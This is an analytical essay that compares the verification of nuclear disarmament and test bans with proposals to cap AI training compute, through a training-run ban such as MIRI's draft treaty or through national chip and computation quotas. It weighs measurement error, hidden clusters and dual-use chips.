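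Warheads are also much easier to hide than missiles. The warhead of the American air-launched cruise missile reportedly weighs less than 300 pounds (136 kg) and is under three feet long. According to Fetter and Oelrich, an ordinary truck could carry dozens of warheads, and a building the size of a family house could store them. Detectors can pick up an unshielded warhead's radiation only within about 100 metres, and shielding easily absorbs it. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could put a government's success in hiding such material in doubt.

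A ban on warheads would also leave much of the supporting system in place, because countries would keep bombers and missiles for conventional weapons. A country that cheated could give its hidden nuclear bombs the same attachments as conventional ones, so that ordinary aircraft could carry them.

Hidden warheads still need some attention. Richard Garwin, whom Perkovich and Acton quote, pointed out that a government would have to keep records, guard the store, probably maintain the warheads, and tell at least a few people what they were for. Most modern warheads also contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half every 12 years. Fetter and Oelrich calculate that keeping a warhead usable for another 50 years would take 16 times the tritium it started with. But a cheating government could save tritium from dismantled warheads or rely on simpler designs that need none.

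Fetter and Oelrich think a human source is the surest way to find a hidden stock, and they suggest offering informants cash rewards and protection. Sceptics cite the Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed secret long after the 1972 treaty banned such weapons, while supporters of whistle-blowing note that an insider eventually revealed it.

### Accounts that do not balance

Inspectors could also look for hidden warheads indirectly, by accounting for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the explosive materials in nuclear weapons. They would work out how much of each a country had ever produced, then subtract what it had used up and what it could show them. Any remainder might be in a secret store.

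But even honest accounts do not balance. Between 1994 and 2002, the United States and Britain compared their own records with what they actually had:

| Material | Tonnes in the records | Tonnes found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plutonium | 102.3 | 99.5 | 2.8 missing |
| US highly enriched uranium | 623.5 | 620.3 | 3.2 missing |
| UK plutonium | 3.22 | 3.51 | 0.29 extra |
| UK highly enriched uranium | 21.64 | 21.86 | 0.22 extra |

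Perkovich and Acton estimate that the missing American material would be enough for about a thousand warheads. At the International Atomic Energy Agency's allowance of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium per weapon, it would make about 480. Britain's surplus is a sign that poor records and measurements can produce such gaps without any cheating. Foreign inspectors would know even less than the two governments did. The United States used at least 3.4 tonnes of plutonium and 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in test explosions, and nobody can now weigh that material.

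Old reactors provide some independent evidence. Many of the reactors that made plutonium for weapons contained graphite, and measuring trace elements in the graphite gives an estimate of how much plutonium a reactor produced. Acton, in *Verification issues*, reports a test of this method at Trawsfynydd, a British nuclear power station. The estimate was 3.63 tonnes, which was within 100 kg of the correct answer, but 100 kg of plutonium is enough for about 12 bombs.

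Fetter and Oelrich turned these uncertainties into a rough estimate of how much each country could hide. They assumed that inspectors could confirm a country's total to within 5%, and that a cheat would feel safe hiding a fifth of that margin. Russia had enough material for about 60,000 weapons, so it could hide enough for

$$60{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 600$$

The same calculation gives 400 for the United States, 20 for France, 10 each for China and Britain, and one each for India, Israel and Pakistan. The inventories are from the early 2000s and the one-fifth is a guess, so only the rough scale is meaningful. On these figures, China or Britain could have kept about as many warheads as the ten hidden in the opening example, and Russia and the United States could have kept hundreds. A former Chinese nuclear official told one of the Carnegie study's authors that the uncertainties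 in the American and Russian accounts were larger than everything China had ever produced.

South Africa did persuade other countries that it had disarmed. It dismantled six nuclear weapons and an unfinished seventh between 1990 and 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency could conclude only that the uranium figures were reasonably consistent, but South Africa gave inspectors free access to its sites, records and staff. But it had produced little material, and after a change of regime it had little reason to cheat. Perkovich and Acton doubt that openness would reassure rivals as easily if they still distrusted each other.

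Fetter and Oelrich think that confidence might rise significantly after 10 to 20 years without signs of cheating, because any hidden warheads would have needed maintenance by then. High confidence might take several decades, until the last weapon scientists had died. The objection is therefore most serious in the first years after disarmament.

### Would ten warheads be decisive?

Fetter and Oelrich think zero does not demand more certainty than a ceiling. They argue that a cheat would need dozens of warheads to stop other countries from attacking it or rebuilding their own arsenals, and dozens more in reserve. They put the militarily significant number between several dozen and a hundred. If they are right, inspectors could miss ten warheads and still meet Nitze's standard, though Russia and the United States would remain a problem.

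As evidence, they cite about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. That side prevailed in three-quarters of them, but its conventional superiority was enough to explain every success except the Berlin crisis of 1948. Nuclear weapons did not prevent American defeat in Vietnam or Soviet defeat in Afghanistan.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Fetter and Oelrich call it suggestive and note that it leaves out any crises that nuclear weapons prevented. Other nuclear powers existed for almost the whole period, and some of them supported the side without nuclear weapons. So the crises after 1949 can't show how a government would behave if it alone had nuclear weapons.

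The number of hidden warheads that matters also depends on the country under threat. Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation envoy, argued in The New Atlantis (2010) that a single warhead on a long-range missile could destroy any country's capital. The United States might accept some uncertainty about a few hidden warheads, but a tiny country such as Israel might not. A worldwide ban would have to satisfy both, which lowers the acceptable margin of error.

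Krass objected instead that Wiesner had assumed countries would distrust each other as much at the end of disarmament as at the beginning. He thought that countries with fewer weapons would not necessarily need more verification, and that if disarmament were really under way, the demands on verification would at worst stay constant. Fetter has suggested that verification might need to be strictest at around 100 warheads, after which a clean record would let countries give up the rest without increasingly strict checks.

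Perkovich and Acton see some support for this in the INF Treaty, whose parties let inspections lapse while the ban continued. But they were writing in 2008, before the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M729 missile. That dispute suggests that trust can decline after inspections end, and a ban on all nuclear weapons would have to survive such a decline.

### Rebuilding after a breach

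Nitze's standard also depends on whether other countries could respond in time. Fetter and Oelrich note that a country that cheated could not threaten anyone without revealing its warheads. Other countries might then rebuild their arsenals within six months to two years, and knowing this would help deter a country from cheating.

Some proposals would shorten that period. In 1984 the American writer Jonathan Schell suggested that former nuclear powers keep material, factories and trained workers ready to make new weapons within weeks. Other countries could then tolerate a larger hidden stock, because its owner would have less time to exploit it. But a country could also use these factories to cheat, so inspectors would have to watch them. Perkovich and Acton add that the inspections would reveal the factories' locations, which could make the factories targets.

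Schelling thought that preparations to rebuild nuclear weapons would be dangerous in themselves. He imagined a dozen or so countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and targets already chosen among each other's nuclear facilities. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another was about to rebuild first. The country that did could use its first few weapons to destroy its rivals' facilities or force them to surrender.

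His argument that zero is unwise would apply even if inspectors had proved that every warhead was gone, whereas Wiesner's objection is about whether zero can be verified. *What's Next?*, Perkovich and Acton's answer to their critics, makes a similar distinction. They write that verification cannot be perfect, but that even perfect verification would leave the problem of stopping a country that chose to break the ban. Only one of the critics who replied to their study concentrated on the chapter about verification.

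### Large and small nuclear tests

The same trade-off arises with nuclear tests, but there the ban does better. The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit was about how American analysts converted distant seismic signals into explosive power. The rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbed less of the energy than the younger rock in Nevada, so the same bomb produced a stronger signal there. Hafemeister explains in *Summing Up* that the US government had underestimated this difference when it accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. American geophysicists had predicted the mistake. Measurements at both sites in 1988 supported them, and in 1990 the Bush administration reversed the finding.

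Under a total ban, analysts need to know only whether an explosion was nuclear, not how large it was. They can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the first ground movement it causes. An explosion compresses the ground in all directions, while an earthquake compresses it in some and stretches it in others.

A limit can avoid the conversion problem too. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75 on the Richter scale. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the United States chose seismic magnitude over explosive power because the same bomb can produce very different signals in different kinds of rock.

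But a total ban also requires analysts to look for much smaller explosions. Below about one kiloton, monitoring becomes harder, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. A country could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A one-kiloton test would need a cavity with a radius of about 20 to 25 metres. If the bomb turned out five times as powerful as its designers expected, it would have needed five times the volume.

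Opponents of a total test ban argued that tests below a kiloton could still help a country develop battlefield weapons and study weapon physics. Hafemeister replied that a country developing hydrogen bombs would need larger tests, which others could easily detect. If he is right, the smallest test useful for developing hydrogen bombs is roughly the smallest that monitors can reliably identify. A total ban then avoids arguments over yield without requiring much more than monitors can do.

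### When the objection succeeds

The objection defeats the case for zero if a breach too small for inspectors to find could be decisive before the other parties had time to respond. That could be true of nuclear weapons in the first years after disarmament, especially while Russia or the United States might be hiding hundreds of warheads. It was not true of the INF Treaty and is probably not true of most nuclear tests. For a ban on AI training, it depends partly on how much damage a single hidden run could do.

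A very low ceiling has nearly the same weakness as zero. If each country may keep ten warheads, ten hidden ones would double an arsenal, and inspectors would have to track the legal ones as well. A country is safer from hidden warheads if it keeps enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. Achilles Zaluar, one of the critics Perkovich and Acton answer, proposed reducing the world's nuclear weapons to a few hundred as a step towards abolition. He thought this would bring many of the benefits of abolition without its alleged dangers.

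## Would a ban on large training runs be easier to check than national compute quotas?

Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs look for any run that is too big, while those enforcing a national compute quota have to add up chips or computation across the whole country. This resembles the choice between banning missiles and allowing 100 of them, except that training runs can be any size, so inspectors have to measure something under both rules.

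### What a ban would forbid

One of the most detailed proposals for a ban is the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to block the creation of superintelligent AI until it is safe. The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires a country to report in advance any run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Smaller runs need no report. Using a fast, low-precision number format, 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$.

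A more lenient version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the developer go ahead if the inspecting agency neither replied within 30 days nor extended its review.

A separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training after a model's first large-scale training. Under the draft, post-training also includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can forbid people from modifying them heavily.

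Under this second limit, inspectors cannot judge a run by its size alone. With approval, a run of $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP is legal if it creates a new model but illegal if it improves an old one, so inspectors have to know whether the developer started from an existing model. They also have to know which runs are exempt, because the treaty's technical body could authorise runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

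Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap before MIRI's draft did. Their 2023 proposal was a treaty that would ban training above $10^{21}$ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which MIRI would start monitoring. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this and similar proposals, then suggests a "conditional" treaty of its own. A run above that treaty's threshold would be legal, but the developer would have to accept audits of the model, its security and the company's internal controls. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. Inspectors who discovered a very large run would therefore need to know whether the developer had submitted to the audits before they could establish a violation.

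The proposed bans also have very different thresholds. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in 2026, four would make training illegal above a set amount of compute: one at $10^{24}$ FLOP, one at $10^{25}$ and two at $10^{27}$.

### Quotas on chips and quotas on computation

Several recent proposals would limit computing power without dividing it among countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists quotas on compute use and limits on chip production among the rules an agreement could set. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, recommends worldwide limits by type of use. According to a critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no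 record of what users type, and up to 100 billion for services without such privacy.

In August the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan for American companies. One option would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

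The United States came closer to national limits in January 2025, when it issued a rule on exports of AI chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule capped exports to a middle tier of countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The government has since rescinded it. The United States had also imposed the rule unilaterally, so no other country had to agree to the numbers or let inspectors check them.

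A negotiated national quota could limit the number of chips a country owns (a stock quota), for example to 1 million H100-equivalents, or the computation it uses for training each year (a flow quota), for example to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

Inspectors would check a stock quota by counting chips. MIRI's draft already describes a suitable register. Each country would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so a country could not hide chips by reporting them broken.

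Inspectors then have to convert different chips into one unit. MIRI's draft multiplies the operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip with twice that score counts as two H100-equivalents. The score is a rough guide to a chip's usefulness for training, which also depends on its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

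To check a flow quota, inspectors have to measure how much computation a site has done. The number of chips there gives only an upper limit. Inspectors also need to know how heavily the chips were used, in which number format, and how much of the computation was for training. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts disagree about what to include. Some would count only a model's first large-scale training, while others would add post-training and the computation used to run the model. Chips that metered their own computation would help, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists such metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance.

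### What one discovery proves

The ban and the two quotas differ on four points that matter for verification:

| | Ban on runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Stock quota | Flow quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors must observe** | The size of each large run, and what model it started from | Every AI chip in the country, and its type | All training in the country, all year |
| **What single finding proves a breach** | One unauthorised run clearly above the limit | One unregistered chip, if the treaty requires registration | Usually none |
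| **Where measurement error enters** | Runs close to the limit | Hidden chips, and conversion to H100-equivalents | Every site's meter |
| **What permitted activity gives cover** | Smaller runs and inference | Owning legal chips | Legal training and inference |

The ban's main advantage, shown in the second row, is that a single run can prove a breach. If inspectors can show that a developer carried out an unauthorised run of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, they don't need to know anything else about the country. Under a flow quota of $10^{27}$ FLOP a year, the same run would use 0.5% of the allowance, and would be a breach only if the country had already used more than 99.5% of it.

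Under a ban, inspectors would still have to find large training runs. The American AI company Anthropic, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, considers arms control much harder for AI than for other technologies and warns that training runs are far easier to conceal. Inspectors would also have to tell training from inference.

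Registering chips by serial number can give a stock quota much of the ban's advantage. An inspector who finds an unregistered rack of chips has evidence of a breach without counting the rest. Fetter and Garwin's tags would serve the same purpose for missiles.

Computation cannot carry a serial number. The closest equivalent is a cap built into the chip that would stop it after an approved number of operations, one of the mechanisms Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. If every legal chip had a reliable cap, inspectors could look for chips without one. Until engineers can build caps that a government cannot defeat, inspectors will have to check a flow quota by adding up measurements.

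### Ten sites and one quota

A simple example shows what happens to measurement errors in a flow quota. Suppose a country may spend $10^{27}$ FLOP a year on training and divides this equally among ten sites, so each site performs $10^{26}$. Each site has a meter that is typically off by 5%. (The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has yet built and tested meters for this purpose.)

If the errors are independent, some meters will read high and others low, and the errors will partly cancel. The typical error in the total is

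$$\sqrt{10} \times 0.05 \times 10^{26} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about 1.6% of the quota. This is more accurate than any one of the meters, but it still equals about 16 training runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

If all ten meters have the same fault, their errors don't cancel, and adding more sites would not help. Ten meters that each read 5% low understate the total by 5%, which is $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or fifty training runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP each.

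Shared errors are quite likely. The sites might use meters from one manufacturer, or inspectors might apply the same wrong assumption about a chip's speed at every site. American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had a shared error of this kind. A government that wanted to cheat would also try to bias all the meters in the same direction.

A limit on the percentage of compute used for training would be less affected by an error shared by all meters. If every meter at a company reads 5% low, its training compute and total compute both appear 5% smaller, so the percentage stays correct. This favours the AI Futures Project's plan for companies, although the plan doesn't limit total compute. Under the plan, a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could use 5% of them, or 50,000, to improve its models, enough to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 14 hours.

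The fifty hidden runs may be a smaller problem for the flow quota than they appear. A country that hides them exceeds its quota by 5%, and its rivals might not care, just as Rhinelander did not care about a 6,001st warhead. The error is serious if the treaty is meant to prevent individual runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP, but a yearly quota of $10^{27}$ FLOP would allow a thousand of those even if the meters were perfect.

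### A run close to the limit

Measurement error also makes the ban hard to check when a run is close to the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Suppose a developer carries out a run of $1.03 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the meter is again typically off by 5%. The chance that it reads below the limit is a little over one in four. A developer who stops at $0.97 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP has about the same chance of appearing to break the rule.

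Inspectors could avoid most false accusations by ignoring readings below $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but they would then miss about half of the runs that actually used that much compute. The same problem arose under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for nuclear tests near its limit.

But the amount in dispute is much smaller. A 5% error on one run at the limit is $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the shared error on the quota. The error also matters only for runs near the limit. A rough measurement would be enough to show that a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP was illegal. Honest developers could avoid suspicion by planning runs of no more than $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have approved any declared run of that size and could monitor its progress.

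Developers might also try to divide a large run into smaller ones. Someone could post-train an existing model ten times, using $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each time. Each run would be below the limit of $10^{23}$, but the total would be nine times the limit. A treaty has to define when successive runs on one model count as a single run. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs if the developer declared them, but secret runs would be harder to add up. A flow quota avoids this problem because it counts all training, however the developer divides it.

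Small hidden sites are also a bigger problem for the ban than for a quota. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, working for a year at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, could perform about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is enough for 12 forbidden runs, but only 1.3% of a flow quota of $10^{27}$ FLOP, and the chips are only 0.1% of a stock quota of 1 million. Wiesner's warning about hidden warheads applies here. If one forbidden run could be decisive, inspectors have to find much smaller violations under the ban than under a generous quota.

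By MIRI's account, a single hidden run slightly above the limit would probably not be decisive at first. Scher and colleagues chose $10^{24}$ FLOP because they expect models trained below that level with current algorithms to be safe, and they wanted some margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the hidden run would produce something like the models people already had. Inspectors could miss it and still detect a dangerous violation in time, provided the limit did leave a safety margin and the cheater did not have much better algorithms.

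A ban on large runs should be easier to verify than a flow quota. Both require inspectors to know what chips are doing, but the ban lets them concentrate on large runs and does not depend on an accurate national total. The comparison with a stock quota is closer, because counting chips is simpler than measuring what they do.

### Who gets how much

A quota also requires governments to agree on a number for each country. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). If the United States and China each received a stock quota equal to China's share, the United States would have to give up four-fifths of its chips. If quotas followed existing shares, China would have to accept a fifth of the American level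 for as long as the treaty lasted.

American policy debates suggest how hard it would be to agree on national compute quotas. After Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, Phillips-Robins and Tan argued in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) that export rules should focus on keeping America ahead in total computing power. An official who took that view would see equal quotas as a defeat.

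Other countries would also want a share. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, named several that stood to lose from the American export caps. Malaysia was on track to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also based their AI plans on getting more computing power. Under a worldwide quota, each of these countries would have to negotiate a limit.

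A training ban avoids this because $10^{24}$ FLOP is the same limit for everyone, so negotiators do not have to write the countries' relative positions into the treaty as numbers. Countries would still argue over who gains. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that the United States would give up its technological lead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a response to the AI Futures Project's scenario, Friedman argues that Washington would reject a deal that let Chinese companies catch up, while Beijing would regard one that preserved a decisive American lead as "technologically enforced containment." His objection applies to a training ban too, since any halt changes or freezes the countries' relative positions.

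The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI, a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over computing power, chip factories and skilled people. This objection is stronger against a quota on chip stocks than against a training ban, because a quota restricts hospitals and banks as well as AI developers, whereas a ban on the largest runs leaves most uses of the same chips alone. But the ban depends on computing power remaining the main obstacle to more capable AI, and talent and algorithms can partly replace it.

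### What a chip quota leaves open

The best argument for a stock quota is that inspectors can count chips without having to read code, see training data or decide whether a computation is research. Companies and armed forces might accept such counts more readily than inspections of their work.

New chips are also relatively easy to count where they are made. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk counted missiles leaving the plant.

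Chips already in use are harder to track. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If a quota allowed a country 5 million chips and inspectors could find 4.8 million, they could not be sure it had complied. They would be in the same position as the American analysts who thought in 2024 that Russia was close to its warhead limit.

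A more basic weakness is that a stock quota does little to prevent one very large run. A country with 1 million H100 chips could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 40 minutes and $10^{27}$ in 29 days, without exceeding its quota. For a quota to keep a country from completing a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP within a year, it would have to allow only about 80 chips:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3.5 \times 10^{19} \times 365} \approx 80$$

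No government is likely to accept that, because it would end most uses of AI as well as training. A flow quota has a similar weakness. A country could use its whole allowance of $10^{27}$ FLOP on one run, a thousand times the size of the largest run MIRI would allow. To prevent this, the treaty would also have to limit individual runs, and inspectors would have to check both the quota and the limit.

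A stock quota does help with breakout, the problem Smith raised about stored Russian warheads. Under a training ban, a country can keep millions of chips for permitted work and use them for a forbidden run as soon as it leaves the treaty. MIRI accepts this risk in its draft to preserve the benefits of existing AI. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A moderate quota would also slow down a country that broke out, though by less.

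Some supporters of an agreement prefer to let the number of chips grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people behind the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that more computing power is good as long as countries are cooperating. In case cooperation breaks down, the plan relies on each country being able to destroy the other's chips. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer chips were heading for about twice the current level, the plan suggests either capping it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips to be useless for training.

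### Why a fixed limit gets looser

Both kinds of rule weaken as algorithms improve. The 2025 MIRI draft uses an estimate, from a 2024 study of language models, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would be worth as much after $t$ years as a run of

$$10^{24} \times 3^{t} \text{ FLOP}$$

is worth today. After two years a developer could stay within the ban and train a model that would now take $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and after three years one that would now take $2.7 \times 10^{25}$. A flow quota of $10^{27}$ FLOP would also go nine times as far after two years, and so would the chips that a stock quota allows. Converting to H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips but not for better algorithms.

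To keep the same level of ability out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and each cut would make the ban harder to verify. After two years, 111 H100 chips could train a model in 29 days that would need 1,000 chips for the same time today. After four years, 12 chips could do it, which is fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft would let people keep outside monitored facilities.

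Smaller clusters are also harder to see. In their 2026 review, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its large cooling equipment, if nobody has tried to hide it. A site with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. At the rate in MIRI's draft, a project that needs a site with 10,000 today would fit in the container in a little over four years.

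The limit is politically easier to revise under a ban, because one new number applies to everyone. Cutting national quotas by two-thirds would reopen the argument over each country's share. Under a stock quota, it would also require each country to remove two-thirds of its chips.

The proposals disagree about how often to revise the limit. Miotti and Wasil wanted a review at least once a year, while other researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite suggest one every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use ability tests to guide revisions, lowering the limit whenever a new model matched an earlier one while using less computation. That works only for models that regulators can test. A country that secretly improved its algorithms could benefit from the old limit until others made the same improvements.

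To slow improvement in algorithms, MIRI's draft would ban some AI research and allow developers to use only techniques from an approved list in any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to read code and interview researchers as well as measure computation. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a ban on research is much harder to verify than a ban on large runs, because a small team can develop an idea without many chips.

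Progress can also come in jumps. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A yearly review could miss a change like that for months. For such cases, MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body lower the limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower limit.

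## Where does the argument break for dual-use chips?

An inspector who found an SS-20 after the INF Treaty's final deadline in 1991 would have proved a breach. A ban on AI training above a threshold leaves the chips themselves legal, so to prove a breach an inspector has to learn what they computed. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and do part of a forbidden training run in the afternoon.

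The permitted SS-25 missile posed a milder version of this problem. American inspectors could tell it from the banned SS-20 by measuring it, but a chip that has done forbidden work looks exactly like one that has not.

A training ban therefore loses most of what makes a total ban easier to verify than a numerical ceiling. A country can hide forbidden runs on legal chips, much as it could hide extra missiles within a permitted force. The factories, power lines and engineers that support forbidden training also support permitted work, so they remain in place under a ban. A single run clearly above the limit is still a breach, whatever else the country is doing, but inspectors have to observe the run itself.

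### How much forbidden work fits among legal chips

Suppose each H100 chip does $10^{15}$ useful operations a second. This is two and a half times the rate assumed earlier, and it requires a fast, low-precision number format. The time that $N$ chips need to reach the limit in MIRI's draft is then

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{N \times 10^{15}} \text{ seconds}$$

| H100 chips | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP |
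|---|---|
| 16 | About 2 years |
| 1,600 | About a week |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours |

MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 chips from monitoring, but these are slow enough to give other countries some time to find them. Large legal data centres are the harder problem because they could finish a training run between daily inspections.

A million chips working for a year perform

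$$10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 3 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

If inspectors could account for 99% of that work, the remaining 1% would be $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough for about 300 forbidden runs. Under a limit of 100 missiles, accounting for 99% of the force would leave them unsure about one missile.

### Why it is hard to tell what a chip is doing

Training and inference differ physically. Both run data through the model in a forward pass, but training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each number in the model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on it.

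Reinforcement learning blurs this difference. A model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a grader scores them. The developer then adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. Making the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the run's computation, and some of the chips may do nothing else. An outside observer might be unable to tell these chips from ones serving a chatbot, because they differ only in where their answers are sent.

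A treaty would have to decide whether those attempts count towards the limit. If they don't, a developer could do a lot of work towards a more capable model without approaching $10^{24}$ FLOP. If they do, inspectors would have to follow the output of chips running ordinary inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable for regulation, partly because models now gain ability from extra computation during inference. It finds no comprehensive framework for governing that computation.

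Developers can also spread a training run over several sites or divide it into stages. Each site or stage may look like permitted work, and inspectors would see a violation only if they could connect them to the same run.

### Technologies that are hard to control

Governments have limited many weapons, even though almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why some attempts to limit weapons succeed and others fail. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of the technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

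Low distinguishability means that inspectors have to look more closely. High integration means that they learn more about unrelated secrets when they do. The two properties give four combinations:

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections |
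| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspections or national intelligence | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. A device that clears debris from orbit closely resembles one that disables satellites.

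"Dual Use Deception" judges distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted to another use. On all four criteria, permitted and forbidden uses of AI chips are hard to tell apart. The chips for both are identical, come from the same factories and sit in the same data centres, and converting them means loading different software. They also have many uses, from banking to military intelligence, so by these criteria they belong in the paper's "dead zone" for arms control.

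That is a reason for pessimism, but a training ban doesn't fit the theory exactly, because it has to separate two kinds of computation that could both be civilian. Vaynman and Volpe also hold monitoring technology constant. If engineers found a reliable way to tell what a chip was doing, its uses would become easier to distinguish even if the chip stayed the same.

### Inspections that reveal too much

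A country may reject even reliable inspections because of what they would reveal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to make a country transparent enough for others to detect cheating, without revealing so much that they could attack it more effectively. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

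In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, $G$ is what the cheat gains from new weapons, and $k$ is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the cheat's expected loss. The cheat loses the reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become known. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

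Suppose $\lambda$ is 10%, $S$ is 10, $G$ is 30 and $k$ is 1. The temptation is then 2, and the agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 11%. If satellites and spies would catch only 5% of attempts, the two states need inspections. But inspectors may also learn where the host's forces are weak. If that knowledge makes an attack more attractive than the agreement, the host is safer refusing inspections.

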